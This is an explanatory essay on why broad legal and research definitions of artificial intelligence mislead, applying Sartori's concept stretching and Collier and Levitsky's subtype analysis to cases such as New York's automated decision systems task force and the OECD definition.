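# How broad definitions of artificial intelligence distort regulation and causal research

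## How laws and studies define artificial intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) usually refers to computer systems that do things people associate with thinking, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program, and to the field of research that builds them. Computer scientists have used the term since 1955 but have never agreed on what it means. People now apply it both to points-based formulas used in benefits offices and to the large language models behind chatbots, which have little in common except that they run on computers. This matters little in everyday talk, but a legislature deciding who must obey a rule, or a researcher studying whether "AI" changed something, has to say which systems count. If the definition covers systems that are too different, the legislature's rule will apply to the wrong ones, and the researcher's average may not describe any of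 them.

New York City struggled early to define the systems it wanted to oversee. In August 2017 James Vacca, a member of the City Council, introduced a bill to make city agencies publish the source code of the algorithms they used to target services, impose penalties or direct policing. City officials objected that the plan was hard to carry out and might let people game the systems. By December the council had dropped the publication requirement, leaving only a task force to recommend how the city should oversee "automated decision systems". Local Law 49 of 2018, which set up the task force, defined these systems as "computerized implementations of algorithms", including machine learning, that make decisions or help people make them. Richardson (2019) recounts what followed in *Confronting Black Boxes*, a critical history from the AI Now Institute, whose co-founder sat on the task force.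 The members made the definition an early priority in the summer of 2018 and spent the autumn and winter mainly on it, but in April 2019 the chairs told the council that they still had none.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) conceded in its final report that, on a literal reading of the law, an employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula may have used an automated decision system, just as much as an agency that runs a sophisticated predictive model. Some members wanted to keep the broad wording because a narrower definition might exclude important tools. Others thought the broad wording would spread the city's attention too thin and make any recommendation unworkable. After many months of trying alternatives, the members gave up on a definition, and their diagram shows the outer edge of "automated decision system" as a dotted line. The task force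 instead wrote criteria for which tools to prioritize, including a tool's complexity, its use of personal information and the size of its possible effect on someone's liberty or finances.

Another obstacle was a lack of examples. Stoyanovich and Barocas (2019), both members of the task force, complained in *Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council* that the city had not identified a single system for them to study. Without examples, it is hard to decide what a definition should cover. The members eventually reviewed four systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments. Whether to include spreadsheets was also a serious question. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* gives the example of an Excel formula that weights the factors deciding who may receive government benefits. A rule that excludes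 spreadsheets would miss that formula, but one that includes them would cover software used at nearly every desk in the city government.

### Models, training and compute

Much of the later argument depends on the difference between a trained model and a formula in a spreadsheet. A person writes the spreadsheet formula and chooses its numbers. A model is also a formula, often a gigantic one, but a computer finds its numbers. The layout of the formula, meaning which numbers multiply which inputs and in what order, is its architecture. The adjustable numbers are its parameters. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) defines a present-day AI model as trained parameters plus architecture, and an AI system as a model together with other components, including an interface, though the boundary between the two is disputed.

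Training starts with parameters that are close to random, so the model's first outputs are useless. The computer feeds in an example, compares the output with the right answer, and works out for each parameter whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. It makes those small changes and moves on to the next example. For a language model, the example is a stretch of text and the right answer is the next fragment of a word, so nobody has to label the data. Once training ends, the developer usually freezes the parameters, and users apply the model to new inputs. No programmer wrote the rules the finished model follows, and in a large model they are hard to work out from the parameters.

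Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are additions or multiplications of numbers with a decimal point. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × word fragments processed.

For each fragment a model processes in training, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, and working out the corrections takes about four more operations. A model with a billion parameters that trains on a hundred billion fragments therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and the largest language models take far more. By the same rough arithmetic, a credit score with twenty parameters, fitted by a hundred passes over the records of 100,000 borrowers, needs about 10⁹ FLOP, which a phone can do in a moment. Compute measures the arithmetic used to train a model and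 does not directly measure what the model can do or how people use it.

### The OECD definition and its descendants

The most widely copied definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that writes policy standards. Its non-binding recommendation of May 2019 described an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people, making predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. Member countries approved a revision in November 2023 to keep the text relevant and technically sound, according to an explanatory memorandum (OECD, 2024). In the revised version, the system pursues "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs", which now include content as well as predictions, recommendations and decisions. Systems may differ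 in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment.

Adding "content" to the definition settled that it covers chatbots and image generators, but the word "infers" is less clear. In *Defining Technologies of our Time* (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), a handbook on legal definitions for legislative staff, two contributors read the word in opposite ways. Margaret Mitchell argues that rule-based programs do not infer in any sense, so the definition misses ELIZA, an early chatbot, and Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. Mitchell says it does cover an ordinary weather forecast, which uses physics equations to turn sensor readings into predictions that lead people to wear a coat. Rumman Chowdhury, writing about a Colorado statute with nearly the same wording, reads "infers" as covering rule-based and statistical systems as well as machine learning.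 The OECD supports Chowdhury's reading, since it counts "knowledge-based approaches" among the techniques it means. When specialists disagree about whether the definition covers Deep Blue, a company's lawyer is unlikely to be sure what it covers.

The uncertainty in the OECD's definition has spread as others have adopted it. Sun and colleagues reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found that most definitions in regulations and standards descend from the OECD's, though they give no exact figure. Christine Custis, in the handbook by Adams and colleagues, names seven instruments that used the 2019 version, from the G20's AI principles to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Her list is somewhat too broad. It includes Canada's directive on automated decisions, which uses a different test, whether a technology assists or replaces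 human judgment, and the final version of the European Union's AI Act follows the later OECD wording. Still, the 2019 version does seem to have been widely adopted. Congress put it into federal law almost unchanged in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020.

Copying the OECD definition into statutes is a problem because the OECD wrote it for a recommendation, and its memorandum expressly leaves liability aside. Sun and colleagues point out that statutes use the same words to assign legal duties. The first federal definition, in the 2018 defence authorization act, was also reused in a setting it wasn't written for. It lists five alternative descriptions of AI. Mark Dalton, another contributor to the handbook, thinks this breadth worked well enough when the Pentagon needed to coordinate offices and track spending. It worked badly when drafters carried the definition over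 into regulation, where people have to know whether a rule applies.

### Four ways of drawing the boundary

A definition of artificial intelligence has to rest on some property of the systems it covers. It can be based on technique or architecture, meaning how developers built the system. The 2018 defence act, for instance, mentions neural networks and machine learning. A definition based on training compute covers every system trained with more than a set number of operations. A definition by capability depends on what a system can do, such as perform a wide range of tasks or act on the physical world, and a definition by use depends on what people do with it, such as screen tenants or grant loans.

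Statutes mix definitions based on capability, technique, use and compute. The OECD's definition is mostly about capability, though the word "infers" suggests technique. The proposed US Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019 defined systems by their use, so its wording needed no update when ChatGPT arrived in late 2022, whereas the OECD saw a need to revise its definition. Lawmakers began using compute last, in the European rules for general-purpose models and in American provisions on "frontier models", the most capable of their time. They did so because a general-purpose model has no single use to regulate.

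### What a legal definition has to do

In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, the legal scholar Jonas Schuett (2019) drew six requirements for judging legal definitions from European and American law. He later revised the paper to cover the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act. A definition must not be over-inclusive, which means covering cases that the rule's purpose gives no reason to regulate. In Europe, this requirement follows from the principle of proportionality. A definition must also not be under-inclusive, because a rule that misses cases its purpose does reach will be ineffective. It must be precise, so that people can tell clearly whether a case falls under it, and understandable, at least in principle, to people without expert knowledge. These two requirements come from the European principle of legal certainty and the American doctrine that courts may strike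 down a statute too vague to follow. The last two requirements are only good drafting practice. A definition should be practicable, so that people can apply it with little effort and with information they normally have, and flexible enough to survive technical progress.

Schuett then graded existing definitions of "AI" against the list, along with definitions based on technical approach, application and capability. Schuett acknowledges that the grades are subjective. The paper does not grade definitions based on compute.

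| Requirement | "AI" | Technical approach | Application | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not over-inclusive | fails | fails | meets | fails |
| Not under-inclusive | fails | fails | fails | fails |
| Precise | fails | meets | meets | meets |
| Understandable | debatable | meets | meets | meets |
| Practicable | debatable | meets | meets | meets |
| Flexible | meets | unknown | debatable | meets |

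Schuett argues against using "AI" to set a law's scope, because lawmakers should use a term that way only if they can define it well. The term covers programs that play games, write text, fake videos, predict protein shapes and diagnose eye disease, and these carry very different risks. Any definition faithful to the term will therefore include many systems that need no rule, and Schuett doubts that better drafting could fix this. Schuett proposes that lawmakers start from the risk they want to reduce and name its causes, preferably several at once. An example is a rule for face recognition systems that police use and that developers built by supervised learning, meaning training on examples labeled with the right answers.

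Schuett argues that "AI" is among the vaguest legal terms, and that leaving judges to interpret it, as they do other vague terms, only changes who has to solve the problem. The Commission's proposal defined AI, but Schuett calls the definition an "empty shell" because the annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk applications, determined what the proposal covered.

All four columns of the table fail on under-inclusiveness. Joining elements with "and" makes a definition more precise but cannot fix this problem, because each added condition can only shrink the set of systems covered. The police rule in the example would miss a face recognition system built some other way.

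Schuett and O'Shaughnessy disagree most about how much the gaps matter. In *One of the Biggest Problems in Regulating AI*, O'Shaughnessy (2022) wants regulators to start with a broad definition and narrow it only where enforcement requires it or where the harm is peculiar to complex systems. The evidence comes from Britain in 2020, when regulators replaced cancelled school exams with grades that an algorithm calculated from teachers' assessments and historical data. The method was decades old, yet it raised the same complaints of bias that people make about deep learning, and senior civil servants resigned. Schuett, by contrast, holds that a recruiting system built on a simple statistical approach does not pose the same risks as one built on supervised learning. That contrast is doubtful, because logistic regression, a standard method in classical statistics, learns a function from labelled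 examples and so meets the definition of supervised learning that Schuett recommends to lawmakers.

### Seven test cases

Grading definitions in the abstract has limits, so it helps to test them on specific systems. The seven below are invented, but most resemble systems already in dispute.

1. A spreadsheet scoring formula. A housing office gives applicants points for income, dependants and time on the waiting list, using weights that officials chose, and a spreadsheet adds them up. No training took place.
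2. A logistic-regression credit score. A lender also adds up weighted facts about a person, giving a total z, and turns it into a probability of default with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The arithmetic is nearly the same as the housing office's, but the weights come from fitting the formula to past loans. Sun and colleagues note that on a strict reading of a 2019 OECD background document such a program is not an AI system by itself, because it lacks an "actuator" to act on the score. Add the bank employee who approves the loan, and it becomes one.
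3. A chess program with hand-written rules. Programmers wrote down how to value a position, and the program searches through millions of them. It may beat any human and it endangers nobody.
4. A protein-design model trained with modest compute. It learns from known proteins and proposes new ones. It cannot hold a conversation, but it might help someone design a medicine or, in the wrong hands, a toxin.
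5. A frontier language model. Its developer used an enormous amount of compute, and it can program, draft contracts and answer questions in chemistry.
6. A small model trained on the frontier model's outputs. Its developer collects the large model's answers and trains a smaller one to imitate them, a method known as distillation. The second training run is cheap, yet the small model may pick up a good part of the large one's ability.
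7. The frontier model inside a hiring product. A software firm connects the model to an interface that reads job applications and ranks the applicants. The parameters are exactly those of the fifth case. The surroundings are new, and so are the people who stand to lose by a mistake.

A rule about machine learning covers the credit score but not the housing formula, although either could harm an applicant just as much. A rule about decisions on people covers the credit score, the housing formula and the hiring product, but not the protein model.

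Legislatures define AI to settle who has duties, while researchers who want to measure what AI does define it to settle what to count or compare. Murdick and colleagues, whose 2020 work Sun and colleagues describe, used experts' judgments and machine learning to define AI research, with competition between countries in mind. For a research definition, it matters little whether an ordinary citizen could apply it, but the things it covers must be similar enough for one number to describe their effect. Suppose a survey asks employers whether they use AI in hiring, and one says yes because of a scoring spreadsheet and another because of a product built on a frontier model. A court can sort out a statute's borderline cases years later, but nobody can separate those two employers afterwards unless the survey also asked what they were using.

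## Concept stretching and the rules against it

Political scientists faced the employers' problem long before hiring software existed. In the 1950s and 1960s comparative politics, the field that compares political systems across countries, expanded from a handful of Western states to the whole world. There were about 80 states in 1946, and the number was approaching 150 when the Italian political scientist Giovanni Sartori wrote *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970). Words such as "constitution", "pluralism" and "participation" had taken their meaning from Western history, and scholars now wanted to apply them to places with very different histories. Sartori asked how far such words could "travel", meaning how many new cases they could cover and still be useful.

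Sartori thought most scholars had taken the easiest way out by loosening the meaning of a word until it fitted the new cases. He called this conceptual stretching. It let researchers cover more countries, but they ended up knowing less about each one. "Participation" is one of his examples. In Western debates it meant that citizens took part in politics of their own accord, while "mobilization" meant that someone else had set them in motion. In worldwide comparisons both terms came to mean almost any political activity. A study could then count a rally that people attended on orders as participation, and report that dictatorships have participation too. That may be true, but the study would not have shown it, because its definition guaranteed the result.

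### Going up and down the hierarchy

Sartori's remedy relies on two terms from logic. The extension of a concept is the set of things it covers, and its intension is the set of attributes something must have to belong. The two usually move in opposite directions. If a concept requires attributes P₁, P₂ and P₃, its extension is the overlap of three sets:

E = E(P₁) ∩ E(P₂) ∩ E(P₃)

Removing P₃ either enlarges the overlap or leaves it unchanged, and adding a P₄ either shrinks it or leaves it unchanged. An honest way to cover more cases is therefore to drop an attribute and say so. The remaining attributes stay as precise as before. Concepts related in this way form a kind hierarchy, which Sartori called a ladder of abstraction, with the general ones at the top.

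His example, taken from the sociologist Neil Smelser, concerns the people who carry out a government's work. "Civil service" belongs to the modern state, so it works for comparing French and English officials but not for a society with no formal state. The next term up is "bureaucracy", followed by "administration", which applies more widely but still carries some of bureaucracy's attributes. The top term is "staff", which comes from Max Weber and fits almost any political arrangement. A researcher who wants to include a tribal kingdom should move up to "staff" and accept that there is less to say about staffs in general than about civil services. Stretching "civil service" to fit the kingdom would hide that loss. Mair's textbook chapter *Concepts and concept formation* compares the procedure to flying a hot-air balloon, which has to shed weight before it can rise.

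Sartori accepted general concepts but objected to what he called a "mere generality", a word that covers more cases only because nobody can tell any longer what it requires. He identified such words by asking what they exclude. Some political theorists of the time explained all politics as the interplay of groups, and Sartori complained that they never said what a group was not. A concept like that applies everywhere by definition, so no evidence can count for or against a claim that uses it.

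### Classification before measurement

Many of Sartori's colleagues hoped to avoid this problem by measuring how democratic a country is instead of arguing about whether it is a democracy. Sartori answered that "how much?" always means "how much of what?". Two countries can differ in their degree of an attribute only if both have it, and deciding whether they have it requires classification. He also described concepts as containers for data. If a concept groups unlike things together, the statistics based on it will too, and a statistician who has never looked at the cases will not notice.

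Mair discusses two political scientists who objected to the rule. DeFelice argued in 1980 that it would forbid comparing democracies with dictatorships, and Jackman argued in 1985 that some concepts, such as national wealth, are inherently matters of degree. Mair replies to DeFelice that democracies and dictatorships can still be compared under the more general concept of a regime. He replies to Jackman that somebody still has to decide what counts as wealth before adding it up. That seems right, but Jackman still has a fair point, since no natural line separates rich countries from poor ones even after people agree on what wealth is. Numerical thresholds for AI have the same difficulty. Anyone with the records can count the operations in a training run, but the count doesn't determine where to draw a line or what the line is for.

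### The cat-dog

Two decades later, Sartori (1991) illustrated the warning with a story in *Comparing and Miscomparing*. A doctoral student has to be original, so he studies the cat-dog. He hypothesizes that all cat-dogs say "bow wow", and a foundation gives him $100,000 to test this around the world. After three years he reports that many do and many do not. He spends another three years and another $100,000 testing whether all cat-dogs say "meow", with the same result. In despair he visits the oracle of Delphi, who tells him that the cat-dog does not exist.

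Sartori's real example was the term "one-party system". Scholars used it for places such as Japan and some American states, where one party kept winning against legal rivals. They also used it for Mexico, where the ruling party licensed a limited opposition, and for the Soviet Union, which allowed no other party. Samuel Huntington had suggested that one-party systems come from deep social divisions. Sartori argued that nobody would ever find out whether Huntington was right, because no single explanation could hold for three such different systems.

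A badly defined category can also lead researchers to reject a true claim. Sartori gives the example of the generalisation that constitutions obstruct tyranny. It may well hold if "constitution" means a document that limits power. If the word means any form of state, every tyranny has a constitution and the generalisation is false.

The story overstates the point. A student trying to show that all cat-dogs have four legs or suckle their young would have succeeded. Sartori partly concedes this when he says that the proper question is always in which respect two things are comparable. Apples and pears are comparable as fruit but not in shape. A mixed class therefore prevents generalisations about the attributes on which its members differ, but not about those they share.

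### When members need not share an attribute

Sartori's rule assumes that every member of a class has all of its defining attributes. Collier and Mahon (1993), in *Conceptual "Stretching" Revisited*, kept most of his framework but showed that the rule can lead researchers to abandon a useful concept. They drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's observation that members of a family often look alike although no single feature is common to all of them. Their example has six cases and six attributes, and each case lacks a different attribute. A researcher begins with a case that has attributes 1 to 5 and treats those five as the definition. The next case lacks attribute 5, so the researcher drops it from the definition, as Sartori advises. The third case lacks attribute 4, and so on until the sixth case, when no attributes are left. The researcher then abandons the concept, even though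 any two of the six cases share four attributes.

Collier and Mahon advise looking at all the cases together before dropping a concept. They add that anyone who keeps a family-resemblance concept has to explain how its attributes fit together, since otherwise there is no reason to keep it. This condition matters a good deal for AI. Mair reports a further worry from the methodologist Gary Goertz, that it is hard to know when to stop adding attributes to a family-resemblance concept. Its attributes are joined with "or", so each new one lets cases in, whereas Sartori's kind of concept joins them with "and", so each new one shuts cases out.

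Other concepts have a central example and variants that share only some of its attributes. Collier and Mahon call these radial categories and illustrate them with "mother". The central case is a woman who contributes half the child's genes, gives birth to the child, brings it up and is married to the father. A birth mother, a genetic mother and a stepmother each have only some of these attributes. "Democracy" is similar. When scholars call a country with competitive elections and few protected rights an "electoral democracy", the adjective signals that an attribute is missing, so the phrase covers more countries than "democracy" alone. Political scientists later named such terms diminished subtypes. The adjective in "bureaucratic authoritarianism" instead adds a requirement to a full case of authoritarianism, so the phrase covers fewer countries. To avoid stretching, a scholar therefore has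 to drop an adjective in some cases and add one in others.

### The case against a broad "AI"

Sartori, Collier and Mahon wrote about governments, and applying their rules to AI is a new use for them. It is a natural one, though, because several critics of the term make complaints that fit together as an argument of Sartori's kind:

1. The things that people call AI share few attributes.
2. A risk or an effect that is present in some of them is absent in others.
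3. Lawmakers and researchers produce rules and estimates for AI as a whole, and people then apply these to particular systems.
4. Therefore the rules reach the wrong systems and the estimates mislead.

In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, a polemic against both AI hype and AI panic, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) argue that if "AI" does not refer to a unified class of technologies, policy meant to govern it will "systematically (and necessarily) fail".

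### How much the cases have in common

*AI Snake Oil* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024), a book by two computer scientists about exaggerated claims for AI, imagines a world where "vehicle" is the only word for any means of transport. People there argue about whether vehicles are good for the environment without noticing that one side means bicycles and the other means lorries. Narayanan and Kapoor think "AI" is such a word, since it covers both ChatGPT and the software that banks use to judge loan applicants, which differ in how they work, who uses them, what for, and how they fail.

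The linguist Emily Bender goes further in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), arguing that the term has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her examples include predicting the shape of proteins, choosing chess moves, translating, matching photographs of faces and generating text. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the things on such a list may not even be of the same type, since "AI" can mean a method, a single model, an application, a research programme, the data centres behind it or a machine that exists only in speculation.

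The law is no more precise. Weitzel's *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects a hundred definitions from sixty-two jurisdictions and international bodies. A third of the jurisdictions offered no definition, and a quarter had one that would cover a cheap calculator or even a sundial, which turns an input (the position of the sun) into an output (the time).

Bender's claim that the systems on her list are all separate and purpose-built is out of date. It describes a chess program or a face matcher, but a large language model uses the same parameters to translate, write code and answer legal questions. Weitzel mentions a single OpenAI model that scored in the ninety-ninth percentile on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test and also did better than most people who sit the American bar exam. The class as a whole is still a mix of dissimilar systems, but it now includes a group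 that have a lot in common, and as these systems improve, they take over more of the others' tasks.

A defender of the word "AI" could accept all this and reply that it is a family-resemblance term, and that this is not a defect. The history supports this reply. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the funding proposal that introduced the name did not try to define it, and the paper itself characterises intelligence by its commonly acknowledged features. The seven test cases can be used to check the reply. The table uses four attributes that people often mention when they explain what is special about AI.

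| Test case | Learned from data | Hard to interpret | Many unrelated tasks | Scores or ranks people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing formula | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Credit score | yes | no | no | yes | 2 |
| Chess program | no | no | no | no | 0 |
| Protein-design model | yes | yes | no | no | 2 |
| Frontier language model | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Small model trained on its outputs | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
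| Hiring product | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 |

The resemblance is much weaker than in Collier and Mahon's example, where any two cases shared four attributes. The housing formula and the protein-design model share none. The chess program has none of the listed attributes, although chess programs are a textbook example of AI. Adding a fifth attribute, such as doing something that takes people mental effort, would bring in the chess program but also the pocket calculator, which is the problem Goertz worried about.

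A lawmaker could still make the concept precise by requiring any two of the four attributes. This would cover five of the seven cases and leave out the housing formula and the chess program. But requiring only one attribute would bring in the housing formula, and requiring three would exclude the credit score and the protein-design model. Sartori objected to treating democracy as a matter of degree for a similar reason, since a researcher can move the cut-off until the awkward cases disappear. It is also unclear what duty would suit both a lender's credit score and a laboratory's protein model, which the two-attribute rule would cover.

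Collier and Mahon's remaining condition is that something must connect the attributes. Two of the four are connected, since a system that learned millions of parameters from data is hard to interpret for that reason. This justifies grouping the protein-design model, the two language models and the hiring product, but not the credit score, which also learned from data but has so few parameters that a person can inspect them all. No such link connects opacity with scoring people, which an official can do by hand. The family-resemblance reply therefore works for a university department or a journal, which loses nothing if its boundary is loose. It does not work for a statute, and the concept it justifies is much narrower than "AI".

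### General is not the same as stretched

A different reply, based on Sartori's own distinction, is that "AI" might just be a concept near the top of its hierarchy, like "vehicle". "Vehicle" is a good word. It covers bicycles and lorries but excludes houses, and traffic law uses it alongside narrower words such as "car" and "motorcycle". The people in Narayanan and Kapoor's imaginary world get confused because they lack the narrower words, not because "vehicle" is too general.

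Critics of AI definitions tend to confuse two faults, excessive breadth and vagueness. New York's definition, which covered spreadsheet formulas, was broad but not especially vague. In Sartori's terms it was a general concept, much too general for its purpose, and the remedy was to add attributes. The OECD's definition has a different fault, because the attribute "infers" is itself vague. This is concept stretching in the strict sense, and the remedy is to define "infers", since adding more attributes would not make it clearer.

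The reply is less convincing for everyday speech. Luccioni and LaCroix observe that public debate and financial markets now largely equate AI with language models and chatbots. Someone who hears that "AI" decides who gets social housing may well picture something like ChatGPT, when the system is a points formula in a spreadsheet. The listener has taken a word from the top of the hierarchy to mean one near the bottom. "Vehicle" rarely misleads like this, because few people hear it and think only of lorries.

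### Whether findings carry over

The second premise does not follow from the first, because things that share few attributes may still share the one that matters. Bicycles and lorries have little in common, yet a law against stealing vehicles can cover both. An applicant has the same interest in learning the reasons for a refusal whether it came from the housing formula or the credit score. Critics therefore have to make their case separately for each risk or effect.

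Luccioni and LaCroix quote Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, who said in 2026 that the world would burn a lot more fossil fuel in the next four or five years, and also that people who want a sustainable future should "lean into AI". They object that the systems most useful for climate work, in materials science, biodiversity monitoring and climate modelling, are mainly predictive models, orders of magnitude smaller than those of the frontier laboratories. Language models, meanwhile, are driving the construction of data centres. Calling both "AI" makes the benefits, which come mostly from the first kind, seem to justify the harm, which comes mostly from the second. The division is probably not quite so neat, since climate scientists can use language models to write their code, but an argument that relies on the shared name clearly fails.

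Luccioni and LaCroix make a similar mistake. They grant that particular tools may help with particular tasks, but say that the time AI saves at work has not yet been quantified, and they cite a trial in which software developers expected AI tools to speed them up by 24% but took 19% longer. The trial tested the tools of early 2025 on experienced open-source developers. Coding tools have improved greatly since, so the result is weak evidence about current ones. Collier and Mahon remarked that stretching can happen over time as well as across countries, because a word stays the same while the thing it names changes, and with AI that change takes months.

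### From the class to its members

For laws, the third premise is sometimes true by construction, because a duty imposed on "AI systems" binds everything that meets the statute's definition, even a sundial. But many laws impose their main duties on narrower classes. The European AI Act opens with a broad definition, but Weitzel's account of it shows that the heavy obligations fall on classes such as high-risk systems and the most powerful general-purpose models. A broad definition does limited damage if meeting it has few consequences on its own. Some laws don't use the broad class at all. Luccioni and LaCroix mention a British act aimed at models that generate child sexual abuse material, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that failure is inevitable, unless that claim is only about rules whose duties apply to "AI" as such.

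Broad definitions of AI can also make estimates of its effects misleading. Suppose half of the employers in a survey rank applicants with a spreadsheet, which saves their staff no time, and the other half use a product built on a frontier model, which saves ten hours a week. The average saving from "AI" is five hours, which is correct for the group but not for any single employer. If nine in ten use the frontier product next year, the average rises to nine hours although neither tool has changed. Statisticians call different tools grouped together in this way hidden versions of treatment. The five-hour average would be wrong as a prediction for either tool, but it is the right figure for calculating the total time these employers saved.

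Luccioni and LaCroix omit a qualification to this conclusion. Rules and estimates for "AI" go wrong when the attribute that matters varies within the class and people still apply them to every member. A broad class does no harm when all its members share the attribute. When they do not, the remedy is usually to name the attribute, much as Schuett advises. Weitzel doubts that any single definition of AI can serve every area of law. Some people who protest against "AI" already name the attribute that concerns them. Many object to the strain on electricity and water. Luccioni and LaCroix report that San Francisco and the state of New York have responded by temporarily halting the construction of data centres, a measure that can be enforced without defining artificial intelligence.

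## Subtypes of AI: narrow, generative, general-purpose, frontier

People usually name an attribute by putting an adjective before a noun, as in "narrow", "generative", "general-purpose", "high-risk" and "frontier" AI. Scholars of democracy did the same in the late twentieth century, when many countries in Latin America, Africa, Asia and the former communist world emerged from dictatorship. The new governments often had some features of democracy and lacked others, so scholars wrote of "illiberal", "tutelary" and "military-dominated" democracies. In *Democracy with Adjectives*, Collier and Levitsky (1997) found hundreds of these phrases and sorted them by how the adjective changes the noun's meaning. They revised the essay in 2009 and again for Elkins and Collier's collection *Working with Concepts* (2026).

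### Democracy with adjectives

An adjective changes a definition, so a reader has to know which definition the writer started from. Collier and Levitsky call this the root concept. For democracy they use a minimal one with two parts: contested elections with full suffrage and no massive fraud, and effective civil liberties such as free speech. Write E for the set of countries with such elections, L for those that protect civil liberties and F for federal states. Then:

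democracy = E ∩ L

federal democracy = E ∩ L ∩ F

electoral regime = E

illiberal democracy = E ∩ (not L)

"Federal democracy" is a classical subtype because it refers to a full democracy with an added attribute. "Illiberal democracy" is a diminished subtype because it refers to a system that has the elections of a full democracy but not the liberties. For scholars who doubt whether a country is a democracy, Sartori recommended using a more general term, of which "electoral regime" is an example.

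Collier and Levitsky apply such terms to Britain, the United States and Guatemala in the mid-1990s. Britain and the United States meet the root definition, and Guatemala probably does not. Calling all three "electoral regimes" avoids labeling Guatemala a democracy, but it puts Guatemala in the same class as Britain. The term "illiberal democracy" avoids the same mistake and applies only to Guatemala, because it specifies which attribute is missing. A diminished subtype can therefore both avoid stretching and tell cases apart, whereas Sartori's method forces a choice between the two.

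Such subtypes blur the boundary between democracies and other regimes. Sartori wanted every country to be classified as either a democracy or not. By the formula above, an illiberal democracy is not a democracy, but a careless researcher may count it as one because of its name. Calling a regime a democracy, even with a qualifier, also makes it sound somewhat respectable. Scholars called Colombia between 1958 and 1974 a restricted, controlled, limited, oligarchical or elitist democracy, until Bruce Bagley rejected all of these labels and, on much the same facts, called it an "inclusionary authoritarian regime".

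Diminished subtypes also depend heavily on a stated root. Collier and Levitsky (2009), in *Conceptual Hierarchies in Comparative Research*, say that the crucial question is "diminished in relation to what?". Guillermo O'Donnell used "delegative democracy" for countries where the other branches of government do little to hold an elected president to account. His minimum definition of democracy did not require such checks, so these countries were full democracies and the term was a classical subtype, even though it sounds like democracy with a part missing. Collier misclassified it in an earlier essay, and the 1997 article corrects the mistake.

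Some scholars changed the root definition of democracy. In Chile, the armed forces kept control of certain matters after military rule ended, and elected governments had little authority over those matters. Several writers therefore required elected governments to have effective power to govern, which excluded Chile, El Salvador and Paraguay despite their relatively free elections. Collier and Levitsky first called this "precising" the definition and later called it changing the definition. Most of the field accepted the new requirement, though Rhoda Rabkin denied that the army's position made Chile a borderline case. Francisco Weffort's proposal to require some social equality, which would have excluded Brazil, did not catch on. Collier and Levitsky regard changing the root definition as the most drastic strategy because it also changes the meaning of every subtype. They warn against "definitional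 gerrymandering", or writing a new definition whenever an awkward case turns up.

The remaining strategy is to shift the overarching concept, the broader category to which democracy belongs. Most scholars treat democracy as a kind of regime. After 1985, some thought Brazil's institutions were too unsettled to be called a regime, so they wrote of a "democratic government" or "democratic situation", which are weaker descriptions. O'Donnell later accepted that Brazil had a democratic regime but denied that it had a democratic state, because public institutions in parts of the country did not protect citizens' basic rights.

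### Adjectives for AI

Applying this scheme to AI terms is new, and it is difficult because AI has no agreed root concept. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* cites a collection of some seventy definitions of intelligence alone. The most practical root is the OECD's "AI system", since so many statutes copy it, but "narrow AI" usually presupposes a different root. The table sorts the main terms and applies them to the seven test cases.

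| Term | Root or overarching concept | Type of term | What the term adds, removes or shifts | Test cases covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | AI system | classical | adds: produces new content | protein-design model, frontier model, small model; hiring product debatable |
| High-risk AI system | AI system | classical | adds: a use or role that the law singles out | credit score, hiring product |
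| Narrow AI | AI system | classical | adds: confined to one task or a few | credit score, protein-design model; chess program debatable |
| Narrow AI | general intelligence | diminished | removes: competence across many tasks | the same |
| General-purpose AI model | AI model | classical | adds: competence across many tasks | frontier model, small model |
| Frontier model | AI model | classical, but tied to a date | adds: among the most capable of its time | frontier model |
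| Automated decision system | decision procedure | shifted overarching concept | shifts: from how the system works to what it decides | housing formula, credit score, hiring product |

"Generative AI" means an AI system that produces new content, and everything true of AI systems in general is also true of it. The term has fit the OECD's root definition of AI comfortably only since 2023, when a revision added "content" to the list of outputs. Under the 2019 wording, which Congress copied into federal law before the revision, a chatbot qualified only if its text counted as a long series of predicted word fragments. "Generative AI" can therefore depend on two different definitions of AI at once, the kind of disruption that Collier and Levitsky expected from changes to a definition.

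The hiring product raises a different difficulty because its model generates text, but the product ranks applicants. It contains a generative model, but it is doubtful whether the product is a generative system. An employer who uses it could honestly answer yes or no to a survey question about using "generative AI", much as O'Donnell could call Brazil democratic or not depending on which noun the adjective modified.

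"High-risk AI system", the European AI Act's term for systems whose use or role triggers its stricter duties, is also a classical subtype, so a system must count as AI before it can count as high-risk. Suppose the housing office's formula wrongly turns away families who need a home. If adding up points that officials chose does not count as "inferring", the formula is not an AI system and cannot be a high-risk one, however much harm it does. A regulator who wants to cover it then has a motive to argue that adding points is inferring, which would stretch the root concept. Collier and Levitsky make the same point about democracy, arguing that classical subtypes leave scholars exposed to stretching because they presume that every case is a full instance of the root concept.

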